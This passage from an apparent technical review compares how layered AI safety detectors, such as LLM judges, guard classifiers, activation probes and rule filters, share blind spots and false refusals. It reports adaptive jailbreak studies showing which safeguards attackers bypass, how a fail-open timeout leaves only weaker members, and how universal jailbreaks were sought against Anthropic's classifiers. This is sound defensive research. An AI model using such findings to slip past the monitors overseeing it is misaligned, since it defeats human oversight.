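$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item.

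*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that another panel, of ten judges built on openly available models, is worth 3.5 independent votes. The shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds (the random starting points of training), so rewriting a judge's prompt is unlikely to make it an independent second judge. These vote counts measure how much evidence a panel's combined vote carries, while Yang's layers measure how often every detector misses at once, so the two are not directly comparable.

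### Earlier measurements with antivirus software

Mixing vendors has worked better for antivirus software, where researchers measured the same thing years earlier. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) collected 1,599 malicious files from a network of decoy computers. They used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, to check each file with 32 engines every day for about a month. The engines compared files with signatures, patterns taken from known malware.

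No single engine caught everything, but 91 of the 496 possible pairs (18%) did when an alarm from either engine was enough. About a third of the pairs beat the best single engine. In some pairs, one engine missed only cases that the other also missed, so adding the other engine caught nothing more.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) later reanalysed the same data in *Diversity for Security*. They excluded the six weakest engines, which nobody would sensibly install and which would have made the gains from combining engines look larger. Of the 325 pairs of the remaining 26 engines, 80 caught every file, as did 1,353 of the 2,600 groups of three. On any given day, no file got past more than 14 of the 26 engines, so any 15 would have caught every file.

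Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with 922 files from August 2012 and found smaller gains. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) tested the best 35 of 42 engines. Fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of groups of three caught every file, and groups needed six engines before more than half of them did.

A perfect score is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. These engines were very accurate, and in the first data set each scanned up to 47,970 combinations of file and day. If two engines each missed 0.1% of them independently, they would share only about 0.05 misses on average, so most such pairs would score perfectly. The overlap is clearer in the hardest files. In the 2012 data, some malware got past as many as 31 of the 35 engines, although no engine missed more than 1.3% overall. Independent errors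 would practically never produce such a case, but it fits well with Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are hard for every detector.

Changing vendor helped more with these engines than with LLM judges, even though the engines all used the same general method. Bishop and colleagues point out that vendors may differ in which malware they write signatures for first. A second engine then shortens the time during which a new file can get through, because the user is protected as soon as the faster vendor has a signature. It can also cover for an engine that loses a signature in an update. Gashi and colleagues show two engines that each repeatedly stopped detecting the same file, but they both missed it on only one day. LLM judges don't have separate lists of known threats that could complement each other in this way.

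None of the three studies measured false alarms, so they cover only the benefit of adding engines. The 1,599 files were less varied than their number suggests, because malware often changes its own contents as it spreads. About two thirds of them appeared only once, but the researchers sorted these into just 81 families.

### Hard cases and shared biases

Two judges may miss the same harmful requests because those requests are hard to classify or because the judges share a bias. If they share a bias, a detector with a different bias could catch what they miss.

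Yang tried to measure how much of the judges' overlap comes from hard cases. For each pair of judges, Yang rated an action's difficulty by counting how many of the other detectors missed it, then compared actions of similar difficulty to see how much of the excess overlap remained. When the ratings used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% of the excess, or 62% with referrals counted as misses. Adding the rule layer to the ratings lowered these figures to 32% and 48%. The rule layer's misses are a poor guide to what is hard for a judge, so including them makes the ratings less accurate. Yang concludes that the true share cannot be determined from the data, and warns against treating the unexplained part as proof of a shared bias.

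Disguised commands do not appear to explain why the judges missed the same actions. Actions containing encoded or indirect commands produced fewer joint misses than other actions of similar difficulty. But very few joint misses involved such commands, so the test could rule out only a strong effect.

Other tasks provide more direct evidence of shared bias. The nine judges in Kohli's panel leaned toward the label "contradiction". It was correct for only 16.5% of items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for about half of the errors that all nine judges made on the same item.

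In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) compared cases where models' biases oppose each other with cases where they coincide. Four models from three companies (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) sorted hundreds of rule conditions by whether software can check them with fixed code or needs a judge. For example, code can check whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate.

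On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and American financial guidance, the models erred in different directions. Of the conditions that needed judgment, GPT-4o assigned 1% to code and Llama assigned 37%. When all four models agreed that code was enough, they were right 97% of the time. But on 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, all four relied on code too readily. They agreed that code was enough for 41 conditions and were wrong about 7, so they were right only 83% of the time. Assigning all 73 conditions to code would have been right 67% of the time.

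Some of these rules are harder to check automatically than they sound. One forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" without the customer's explicit consent. The agent fills in this field itself, so looking it up would not confirm that the customer consented.

Under the any-flag rule, the gateway lets a request through only if every detector passes it. Rhodes's results suggest that how reliable this agreement is depends on the kind of traffic. The same four detectors could have opposing biases on customer emails and matching ones on database commands, and the operator could not tell which from their rate of agreement. The evidence is limited, since only 24 of the 73 conditions required judgment and the task was not harm detection.

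Adding a newer reasoning model to the original four did not help. It relied on code even more readily than they did, so it never disagreed where they all agreed, and the set of unanimous answers stayed the same. A permissive detector likewise adds nothing to a gateway if it clears everything the others all clear.

Shared bias also makes joint misses harder to measure. Rhodes tried to verify the models' answers against another LLM's, but found that agreement with it did not reliably identify the conditions that code could check. If an LLM labels a gateway's test set, any harmful request that both it and the judges overlook will be labelled "harmless" and won't count as a miss. For the third collection in Yang's test, an independent person relabelled every case that an LLM had written and labelled. Excluding the cases on which they disagreed made the labels more trustworthy but probably also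 removed some of the hardest cases.

### How far the result for the rule layer carries

The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of the first two collections, partly because its developers had tuned it on one and added rules after actions in the other exposed gaps. In the third collection, it missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. At that rate, even if the rule layer's misses were fully independent of the judge's, it would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge misses.

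This changes which detectors make the better pair. Yang made 12 comparisons between a pair that included the rule layer and a pair of judges, counting referrals as misses. In the second collection, the pair with the rule layer had significantly fewer joint misses in all 12. In the third, it did better in only one. An operator whose agents mostly manage cloud accounts might therefore gain more from a second judge than from this rule layer, even though the judges tend to miss the same requests.

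Yang also does not claim that the rule layer and the judges miss independently. A φ near zero means the test found no correlation, but a small sample can easily hide one. Yang set a limit before testing for independence. The odds that one detector missed an action could differ by at most a factor of two depending on whether the other missed it. None of the four pairs met this limit after correction for multiple tests, and three had too little data to pass even if the true association had been zero.

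All four pairs met a looser standard, a φ below 0.30. But GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges whose misses were clearly associated, also met it, so Yang rejected the standard as evidence of independence.

Yang also tested the rule layer and the three Claude judges on shell commands from RedCode, a public collection of risky code from another research team. Of the 558 commands they all judged, the rule layer failed to stop 431, and each judge failed to stop between 336 and 407. Yang measured the overlap in misses on a scale where 0 means the greatest possible overlap and 1 means independence. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairs made up of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions.

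The rule layer's misses were still more independent than the judges', but its advantage had shrunk by about half. Much of the new overlap came from commands that were hard for every detector. When Yang compared commands of similar difficulty, two of the three pairs that included the rule layer showed no remaining association between misses, while the judges still tended to miss the same commands.

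## Does the combination hold against someone who adapts to it?

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts each attempt to get past it. Yang did not test the detectors against such an attacker. Yang warns that although the rule layer and a judge are nearly independent, this does not protect against an attack aimed at actions both would miss, because someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, including staged pipelines. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports bypassing 12 defences, most with a success rate above 90%, and *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a 71% success rate against several layers of filters.

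Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence on its own, so they did not measure how much protection a combination adds. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards one at a time and then together. Against their main attack, one detector provided nearly all the protection.

### Seven safeguards, attacked one at a time

The test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each attack three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose a weak model because nobody can tell whether two safeguards fail together if neither ever fails. They then repeated the study on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily.

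The researchers ran two automated attacks that work in different ways, both with full knowledge of each safeguard. The second made far fewer tries. The table shows the share of attempts on Vicuna that ended in a harmful answer, as judged by another language model. "Plain" means the harmful request was sent as written, without an attack.

| Safeguard | How it works | Plain | First attack | Second attack |
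|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with an unusual pattern of tokens | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the target model's activations at an early stage | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads them halfway through | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
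| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Compares the answers to four altered copies of the prompt | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Guard classifier | Classifies the prompt and the reply | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

A gateway could run most of these, but not the probes. The guard classifier is from the Llama Guard family, which Cloudflare's gateway also uses.

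Every safeguard looked adequate on plain requests, mostly because Vicuna itself refuses them. Under the first attack, five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference, the aggregator helped a little, and the guard helped a lot. A fixed test can be very misleading. For example, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain requests but none of the 300 prompts adapted to it.

### Three meanings of failing together

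Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that earlier work tended to run together:

- If someone attacks two safeguards separately, can the same harmful requests succeed against both?
- If both safeguards receive the same prompt, do they both let it through?
- If someone attacks the whole stack, what gets through?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, two safeguards may each miss a request for malicious code under some wording, but each would catch the wording that gets past the other.

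When attacked separately, the six safeguards other than the guard failed on much the same requests, with a correlation φ between failures of 0.49 to 0.65 across the fifteen pairs. Much of this overlap arises because some harmful requests are easier to get out of Vicuna than others, so it doesn't by itself show that the safeguards share weaknesses. When the researchers ran the first attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, the average φ between the successes of two runs was 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a φ distinguishable from that. The difference in difficulty between requests accounts for 71% or 83% of the correlation between safeguards, depending on the method of estimation.

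Pairs that include the guard have much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11. This looks like the independence that a stack needs, but φ can't be much higher when one member fails 3% of the time and the other 72%. For the guard and the likelihood filter, the formula for the largest possible φ gives

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.28}{0.72 \times 0.97}} \approx 0.11$$

The measured value is also 0.11, so practically every request that could succeed against the guard could succeed against the filter too. The low φ therefore doesn't mean that the filter is a useful backup.

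The formula for joint misses requires both safeguards to judge the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. These were the final prompts from their searches, 100 from the unprotected model and 100 from each safeguard. Without any safeguard, Vicuna gave a harmful answer to 73.5% of them. The guard blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the token-anomaly statistic 7. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none.

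The filter and the early-layer probe therefore have a φ of exactly 1 with each other. Each also has a φ of 1 with no safeguard at all, since neither did anything. Both had a threshold meant to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and a lower threshold might have given a different result. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing the unprotected model on the same prompts, because φ alone can't show whether two detectors share a weakness or are both idle.

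Counting blocked attacks can make a detector look more useful than it is. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed how many harmful answers the model gave, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but more of them would have succeeded than of those the probe blocked.

### What gets through the assembled stack

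Finally, the researchers attacked whole stacks on Vicuna. They compared the results with a prediction based on the separate attacks, in which a request could succeed against a stack only if it had succeeded against each member alone.

| Stack | Measured success | Predicted | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six, without the guard | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
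| Likelihood filter + token-anomaly statistic | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Middle-layer probe + early-layer probe | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe + refusal-priming prompt | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly statistic + aggregator | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts and the guard alone let through 9, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few failures, the test had little room to show an improvement, so the other six components may still add protection beyond the guard's. But adding them raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 26 to 83 out of 100.

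None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six safeguards without the guard did better than the aggregator alone, letting through 172 of 300 attempts instead of 194. But results from the separate attacks had suggested that only 142 would get through, so the improvement was less than half of what was expected.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the members, which tests of single safeguards can't reveal. Chance in the attack may explain much of it, though. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, but with a φ of 0.62 they both succeed on only about

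$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

The same method would therefore predict that two nonexistent safeguards stop 7% of requests. For the four real pairs, prediction and measurement differ by 7 to 9 percentage points. The attack on the assembled stack may have succeeded on requests where one of the separate searches failed by chance. Under either explanation, a prediction built from separate attacks overstates the stack's protection.

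### Dependence on one strong detector

If the gateway fails open when the guard times out, each timeout reduces the full stack to the six-member stack. Attack success then rises from 0.02 to 0.57, even though six safeguards still check every request. Testing only the full stack would not reveal this.

A detector that is strong against one attack can also be weak against another, even while it works normally. The guard let through 3% of attempts under the first attack and 19% under the second. The second attack made a median of only 24 tries per request, compared with 720 for the first, so extra effort can't explain its higher success rate. It got past the guard in 55 cases where the first attack had failed, and the reverse happened in 6.

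The guard added very little against the second attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it stopped 81% of attempts, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The refusal-priming prompt, useless against the first attack, had the best result against the second, at 0.07. That result might not hold in a longer attack, since the second one had so few tries. An operator who used the first attack to decide which safeguards to keep would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt.

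A real attacker could try both attacks. At least one worked against the guard in 64 of 300 cases (21%), compared with 228 (76%) against the unprotected model. The guard is still the best of the seven by a wide margin, but it lets through seven times as many cases as under the first attack alone. The figures for assembled stacks come from the first attack, so they don't show whether the other safeguards would make up for the guard's weakness under the second.

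Attackers who adapt limit how far reliability models from software engineering apply. Alotaibi and Ahmed object that these models, including Littlewood and Strigini's, assume a fixed, if unknown, mix of inputs, whereas an attacker can choose inputs after studying what the detectors have in common. They conclude that a safeguard's measured strength, and its φ with another safeguard, hold only for a particular stack, attack and target model. They treat the independence measured against a weak attacker as the most that could remain against a stronger one.

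### How much weight the results can bear

Yang's paper cites one earlier measurement of correlated failures in a stack of safeguards. That measurement comes from the first version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which then had four authors and a different title, so it doesn't independently confirm their results. Yang compares the correlations in that version, 0.30 to 0.75, with those of the LLM judges. In the current version, the range is 0.49 to 0.65.

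In the first version, the researchers also reached the opposite conclusion about predicting a stack's strength. Their attack on the six safeguards without the guard never succeeded, although the separate attacks implied a success rate of 0.19, so they concluded that such predictions were too pessimistic. They have since corrected a flaw in how they randomised their searches, and now find the predictions too optimistic. In both versions, the full stack is indistinguishable from the guard alone. The reversal is a reason not to read too much into an attack that finds nothing, since the search may just have been poor.

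The result on Llama 2 was similar. The first attack succeeded on 15% of requests against the unprotected model, but when the researchers gave that same unprotected model the prompts they had developed against the aggregator, it gave harmful answers to 42% of them. The first attack's search had missed prompts that work, so all the attack rates in the study are best read as minimums.

The other results on Llama 2 mostly fit those on Vicuna. The full stack let through none of 300 attempts, and the guard alone let through 1.3%. Without the guard, six safeguards together let through 6.3%, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate attacks. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%.

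Both targets are small models from 2023, and the attacks used single messages, so the percentages may be very different for current models or long conversations. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the safeguards in only one order. Two of the seven safeguards change the model's input, so the researchers regard the same safeguards in another order as a different system.

Automated grading adds some error. The main grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader rated 167 of them harmful. Counting every refusal to judge as a failed attack would have lowered the success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers by hand, mostly difficult ones, and rated 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 0.03 and 0.74, but they could affect the ranking of the six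 weaker safeguards.

### The strongest case for combined classifiers

Combined classifiers have performed much better in a system that one company designed as a whole for a narrow kind of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Anthropic employees, describes how the company protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

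The first generation of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Later testing found ways past both classifiers, partly because a reply can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't see the prompt. The new system judges each reply together with its prompt while the model is still writing.

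1. A probe reads Sonnet's activations during every exchange and gives it a score.
2. If the score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange also goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores, and refuses if the result is too high:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose any score above 0 counts as harmful. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −1, the combined score is 0.65 and the system refuses. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier −3, the combined score is −0.8 and the reply continues. The any-flag rule would have blocked both replies, because the probe's score is above 0 in each case.

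Guida and colleagues reject averaging scores, but their checks test for different things, so a low score from one is little evidence about the others. Anthropic's probe and classifier test for the same harm, so a confident "harmless" from one is a reason to doubt a weak alarm from the other.

The probe is a single point of failure in this design because the second classifier never receives an exchange that scores low on it. A harmful exchange with a low score gets through even if the classifier would have caught it. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting the probe's threshold low. The probe sends the classifier about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

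Pairing two different kinds of detector seems to matter. Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second, smaller classifier's did, even though the probe was trained on labels from another of Anthropic's classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which somewhat overstates how well the combinations work, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

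Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes, by contrast, blocked none of the adapted prompts on Vicuna. Each of their probes read one layer of a small model, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer of a large model and monitors the reply as well as the prompt. In Anthropic's tests, probes that read fewer layers did worse. But the 7,000 exchanges were old attacks that hadn't been adapted to the probe, so the stronger evidence comes from people who attacked the finished system.

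Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to all eight weapons-related questions in a set. One strategy drew answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of the questions, but none worked on all eight.

Anthropic's version of the older two-classifier system had 13 such partial successes in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The newer system's lower count suggests an improvement but doesn't establish one, also because the two systems protected different Claude models. The test counts only strategies that work on most of the questions, so it doesn't show how often someone with a single question got a harmful answer.

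People with more skill or better tools may also do better than the participants did. In Anthropic's paid testing of an intermediate version, which used two classifiers in sequence and no probe, no strategy worked on all eight questions, but experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, believes it has built the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The institute has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, although some models' safeguards now take more time and expertise to break.

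The new system flagged only 0.05% of queries when Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic to Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The published first-generation system refused 0.38%. The new system also needs only about 3.5% of the extra computation that the older two-classifier system needed.

Most gateway operators can't copy this design in full because they can't run the probe. They could still have a detector judge each reply together with its question, or average the scores of detectors that look for the same harm. On a gateway like Databricks', whose detectors receive only the latest message, even the first option would require the gateway to send the question along with the reply.

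## How many harmless requests are blocked, and what if detectors disagree?

Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent harmless prompts to their seven safeguards, first individually and then as a stack. They counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, whether a detector blocked it or the model itself declined, because the user gets no help in either case. This measure is broader than the false block, which counts only harmless prompts that the gateway stops.

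### Refusals on harmless prompts

The researchers used the 100 harmless prompts that JailbreakBench provides as counterparts to its harmful ones, and a sample of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too often. The table gives the share of prompts that got no answer from Vicuna.

| Safeguard or stack | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.08 | 0.16 |
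| Likelihood filter | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Early-layer probe | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Guard classifier | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| At least one of the seven, each tested alone | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| All seven assembled | 0.83 | 0.995 |

The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic blocked none of the matched prompts, so their refusal rates are Vicuna's own. The priming prompt can't block anything, but with its added instruction Vicuna declined 39 prompts instead of 8. An operator who counted only blocks at the gateway would record no false blocks for the priming prompt.

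If the seven safeguards had refused independently, at least one of them would have refused 81 of the matched prompts instead of 60. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the safeguards reject many of the same harmless prompts. But part of this overlap comes from how refusals are counted, because each safeguard's rate includes prompts that Vicuna refuses anyway. If every safeguard's total includes the same 8 prompts, independent errors on the other 92 would give about 68 refusals, which is much closer to 60.

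The assembled stack refused those 60 prompts and 23 others that no safeguard had refused alone. The any-flag rule can't explain the extra 23 by itself, since a prompt that every detector passes should also pass the gateway. The researchers trace them to the two safeguards that change what the model reads. The priming prompt adds an instruction, and the aggregator sends garbled copies of the prompt. Vicuna might answer a borderline prompt with the instruction, or garbled copies without it, but refuse garbled copies that come with the instruction.

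The researchers also suggest that the probes contribute by reading activations that the other two safeguards have already altered. This is harder to accept because they describe the probes as running earlier, on the original prompt. The guard classifier isn't the cause either, since without it the other six still refused more prompts when assembled (82) than when tested alone (56).

A gateway could cause extra refusals of this kind if it rewrites prompts or adds instructions, but not if its detectors only return verdicts. An operator would find these refusals only by sending harmless requests through the whole stack.

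### How far test results carry over to ordinary traffic

The stack refused 398 of the 400 OR-Bench prompts, but OR-Bench is designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so this doesn't mean the stack would refuse nearly all everyday requests. Without safeguards, Vicuna refused 16% of the sample and Llama 2 refused 88%. With all seven safeguards, Llama 2 answered none of the 500 harmless prompts in the two sets, so that test could not distinguish a good stack from a bad one.

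The middle-layer probe's false-block rate depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set its threshold to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 15% of the OR-Bench prompts and 26% of the matched prompts. None of these figures predicts the false-block rate of another gateway with different users.

The false-block rate can change even when the requests stay the same. In one of Yang's runs, a judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised a false alarm on 6 of 379 harmless actions (1.6%). In a later run, it did so on 76 (20%). The runs differed in batch size and in how the judge received its task, among other things. No log shows which model version answered in the earlier run, so the version may also have differed. Whatever the cause, an operator who had measured false blocks only once could have been wrong by a factor of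 twelve a few months later.

### How often detectors agree

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on about 308,000 sentences from web pages, as part of an audit of how filters treat mentions of gender and regional origin. The detectors were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic safety benchmark. All three have about 8 billion parameters, so size does not explain their differences.

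The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two detectors agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. κ was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but Llama Guard's κ was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

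Suppose two detectors each flag 10% of requests. At a κ of 0.60, they both flag the same 6.4% of requests, and the any-flag rule blocks 13.6%. At a κ of 0.30, they both flag only 3.7%, and the rule blocks 16.3%. In more than three quarters of those blocks, only one detector flagged the request. The κ values were measured on web sentences and could be quite different for users' requests.

### Why detectors disagree

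Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the detectors' policies. Stranisci and colleagues examined sentences that the three detectors flagged but older word lists and toxicity classifiers had passed. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, and three quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the way a text represents people. Qwen3Guard's most frequent categories were non-violent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics.

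Two detectors that disagree for this reason may both be correct by their own policies. Under the any-flag rule, the gateway enforces all the policies at once, which is stricter than any single vendor's policy. For instance, an operator licensed to reproduce certain articles may not need Llama Guard's intellectual property category. If the gateway has a setting for each category, as Cloudflare's does, the operator can switch that one off without losing any protection it wants.

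Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the content that a detector had flagged. This figure is not a false-block rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove a document from a model's training data, not whether to block a request.

The detectors shared some biases despite their disagreements. Among sentences that an older filter had already flagged, all three marked sentences mentioning transgender people as unsafe about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people. Some of those sentences may be harmful. But if the pattern also holds for harmless requests, some groups of users would be wrongly blocked much more often than the average suggests.

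Detectors can also disagree because their thresholds differ. If one copy of a detector blocks scores above 0.5 and another copy blocks scores above 0.8, they will disagree about every request that scores in between. Labels can cause disagreement too. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label as well as safe and unsafe, and Stranisci and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe when they calculated κ.

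A detector may also have learned from its training data to recognize a prompt's topic rather than harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how well their early-layer probe separates different sets of prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.64 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but 0.87 at telling two harmless collections apart. They conclude that the probe is largely a topic detector. If so, its false flags would depend more on a request's topic than on the user's intent.

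### Differences between subject areas

Which of two detectors performs better can depend on the subject area. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 detectors on more than 100,000 artificial examples based on real safety policies from eight areas, such as finance, law and social media. In finance, recall (the share of harmful examples that a detector flags) ranged from 0 to 86%.

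The paper's main results give recall $r$ and the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). The test has about equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so these two figures also imply a false-flag rate:

$$f = \frac{2r}{F_1} - 1 - r$$

The table applies this formula to three of the detectors.

| Detector | Finance: harmful flagged | Finance: harmless flagged (implied) | Messaging: harmful flagged | Messaging: harmless flagged (implied) |
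|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86% | 4% | 82% | 48% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 1% | 85% | 39% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 83% | 74% | 36% | 10% |

In finance, Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian catch almost the same share of harmful examples, but Llama Guard 2 also flags about three quarters of the harmless ones. On messaging platforms, Llama Guard 2 flags far fewer harmless examples than the other two detectors but misses most of the harmful ones. A gateway that combined Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian under the any-flag rule would have at least the higher of their two false-flag rates in each area.

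The implied rates are approximate, and more so if the published scores are averages over categories. They are probably also higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, because the harmless examples are rewritten versions of harmful ones. The detectors tested were those available in 2025, so the results show how much detectors can differ but are not a sound basis for choosing which one to buy now.

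### Differences in what detectors receive

Two detectors can also disagree because one has more context. Of the 14 detectors Kang and colleagues compared, 12 did better on whole conversations than on single messages for code generation, and 13 did for cybersecurity. A detector that reads the whole conversation may allow a message that looks suspicious on its own, while a detector that receives only the latest message, as on Databricks' gateway, may block it.

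Yang's DeepSeek judge wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless actions in the third collection when it received only the action, and 9% when it also received a written description. The descriptions often revealed the right answer, so ordinary context would probably reduce false alarms less.

The channel through which text arrives can affect whether a detector flags it. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. On one benchmark, an off-the-shelf classifier flagged 57.7% of harmless cases with the agent OpenCode, which received the material through its tools, but none with four other agents.

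### The "review" verdict

Some disagreements between detectors exist only because of how a test counts verdicts such as "review", which refers a case to a person. In Yang's study, GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and the other four detectors each returned it for 2 to 17. The table shows each detector's miss rate when "review" counts as a catch and when it counts as a miss.

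| Detector | Review counts as caught | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| Haiku | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| Opus | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| Sonnet | 17.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 9.8% |

If actions flagged for review count as caught, GPT-5.5 misses about one seventh as many harmful actions as the next best detector. If they count as missed, it is only about one percentage point better than Opus.

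Yang lists five conclusions that reversed depending on whether review counted as caught or as a miss, and this is the first. The second is that GPT-5.5's misses seem only weakly correlated with those of the other judges when review counts as caught (φ of 0.15 to 0.25), but φ is at least 0.33 when review counts as a miss. Third, in the second collection, the rule layer with a judge did significantly better than two judges in 6 of 12 comparisons when review counted as caught, and in all 12 when it counted as a miss. The last two, discussed earlier, are the value of a fourth judge and the apparent benefit of mixing vendors. Several of these are changes of degree more than reversals, but counting review as caught made GPT-5.5 look better every time.

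The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show which count is right. In practice, that depends on whether the gateway holds requests until a person decides. If it does, review stops harmful requests but also delays harmless ones, so a fair test would count review as a stop for both. Otherwise, a detector could get a perfect score by sending everything to review.

### Blocking on any flag, or on a majority

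Under the any-flag rule, a gateway blocks a request whenever its detectors disagree, so one poor detector can block many harmless requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, compared detectors of prompt injection on 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs. GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless inputs. A small classifier flagged 44%, and a detector that reads a model's attention patterns flagged 70%. A gateway that combined all three under the any-flag rule would block at least 70% of the harmless inputs, however accurate GPT-4o is.

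The result of a majority vote depends on which detectors are included. Of the three that Stranisci and colleagues compared, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agree with each other most often, so a majority vote would usually match those two and override Llama Guard. The three are also a poor fit for voting because they have different policies, and voting requires detectors that check for the same thing.

### Adding a second stage

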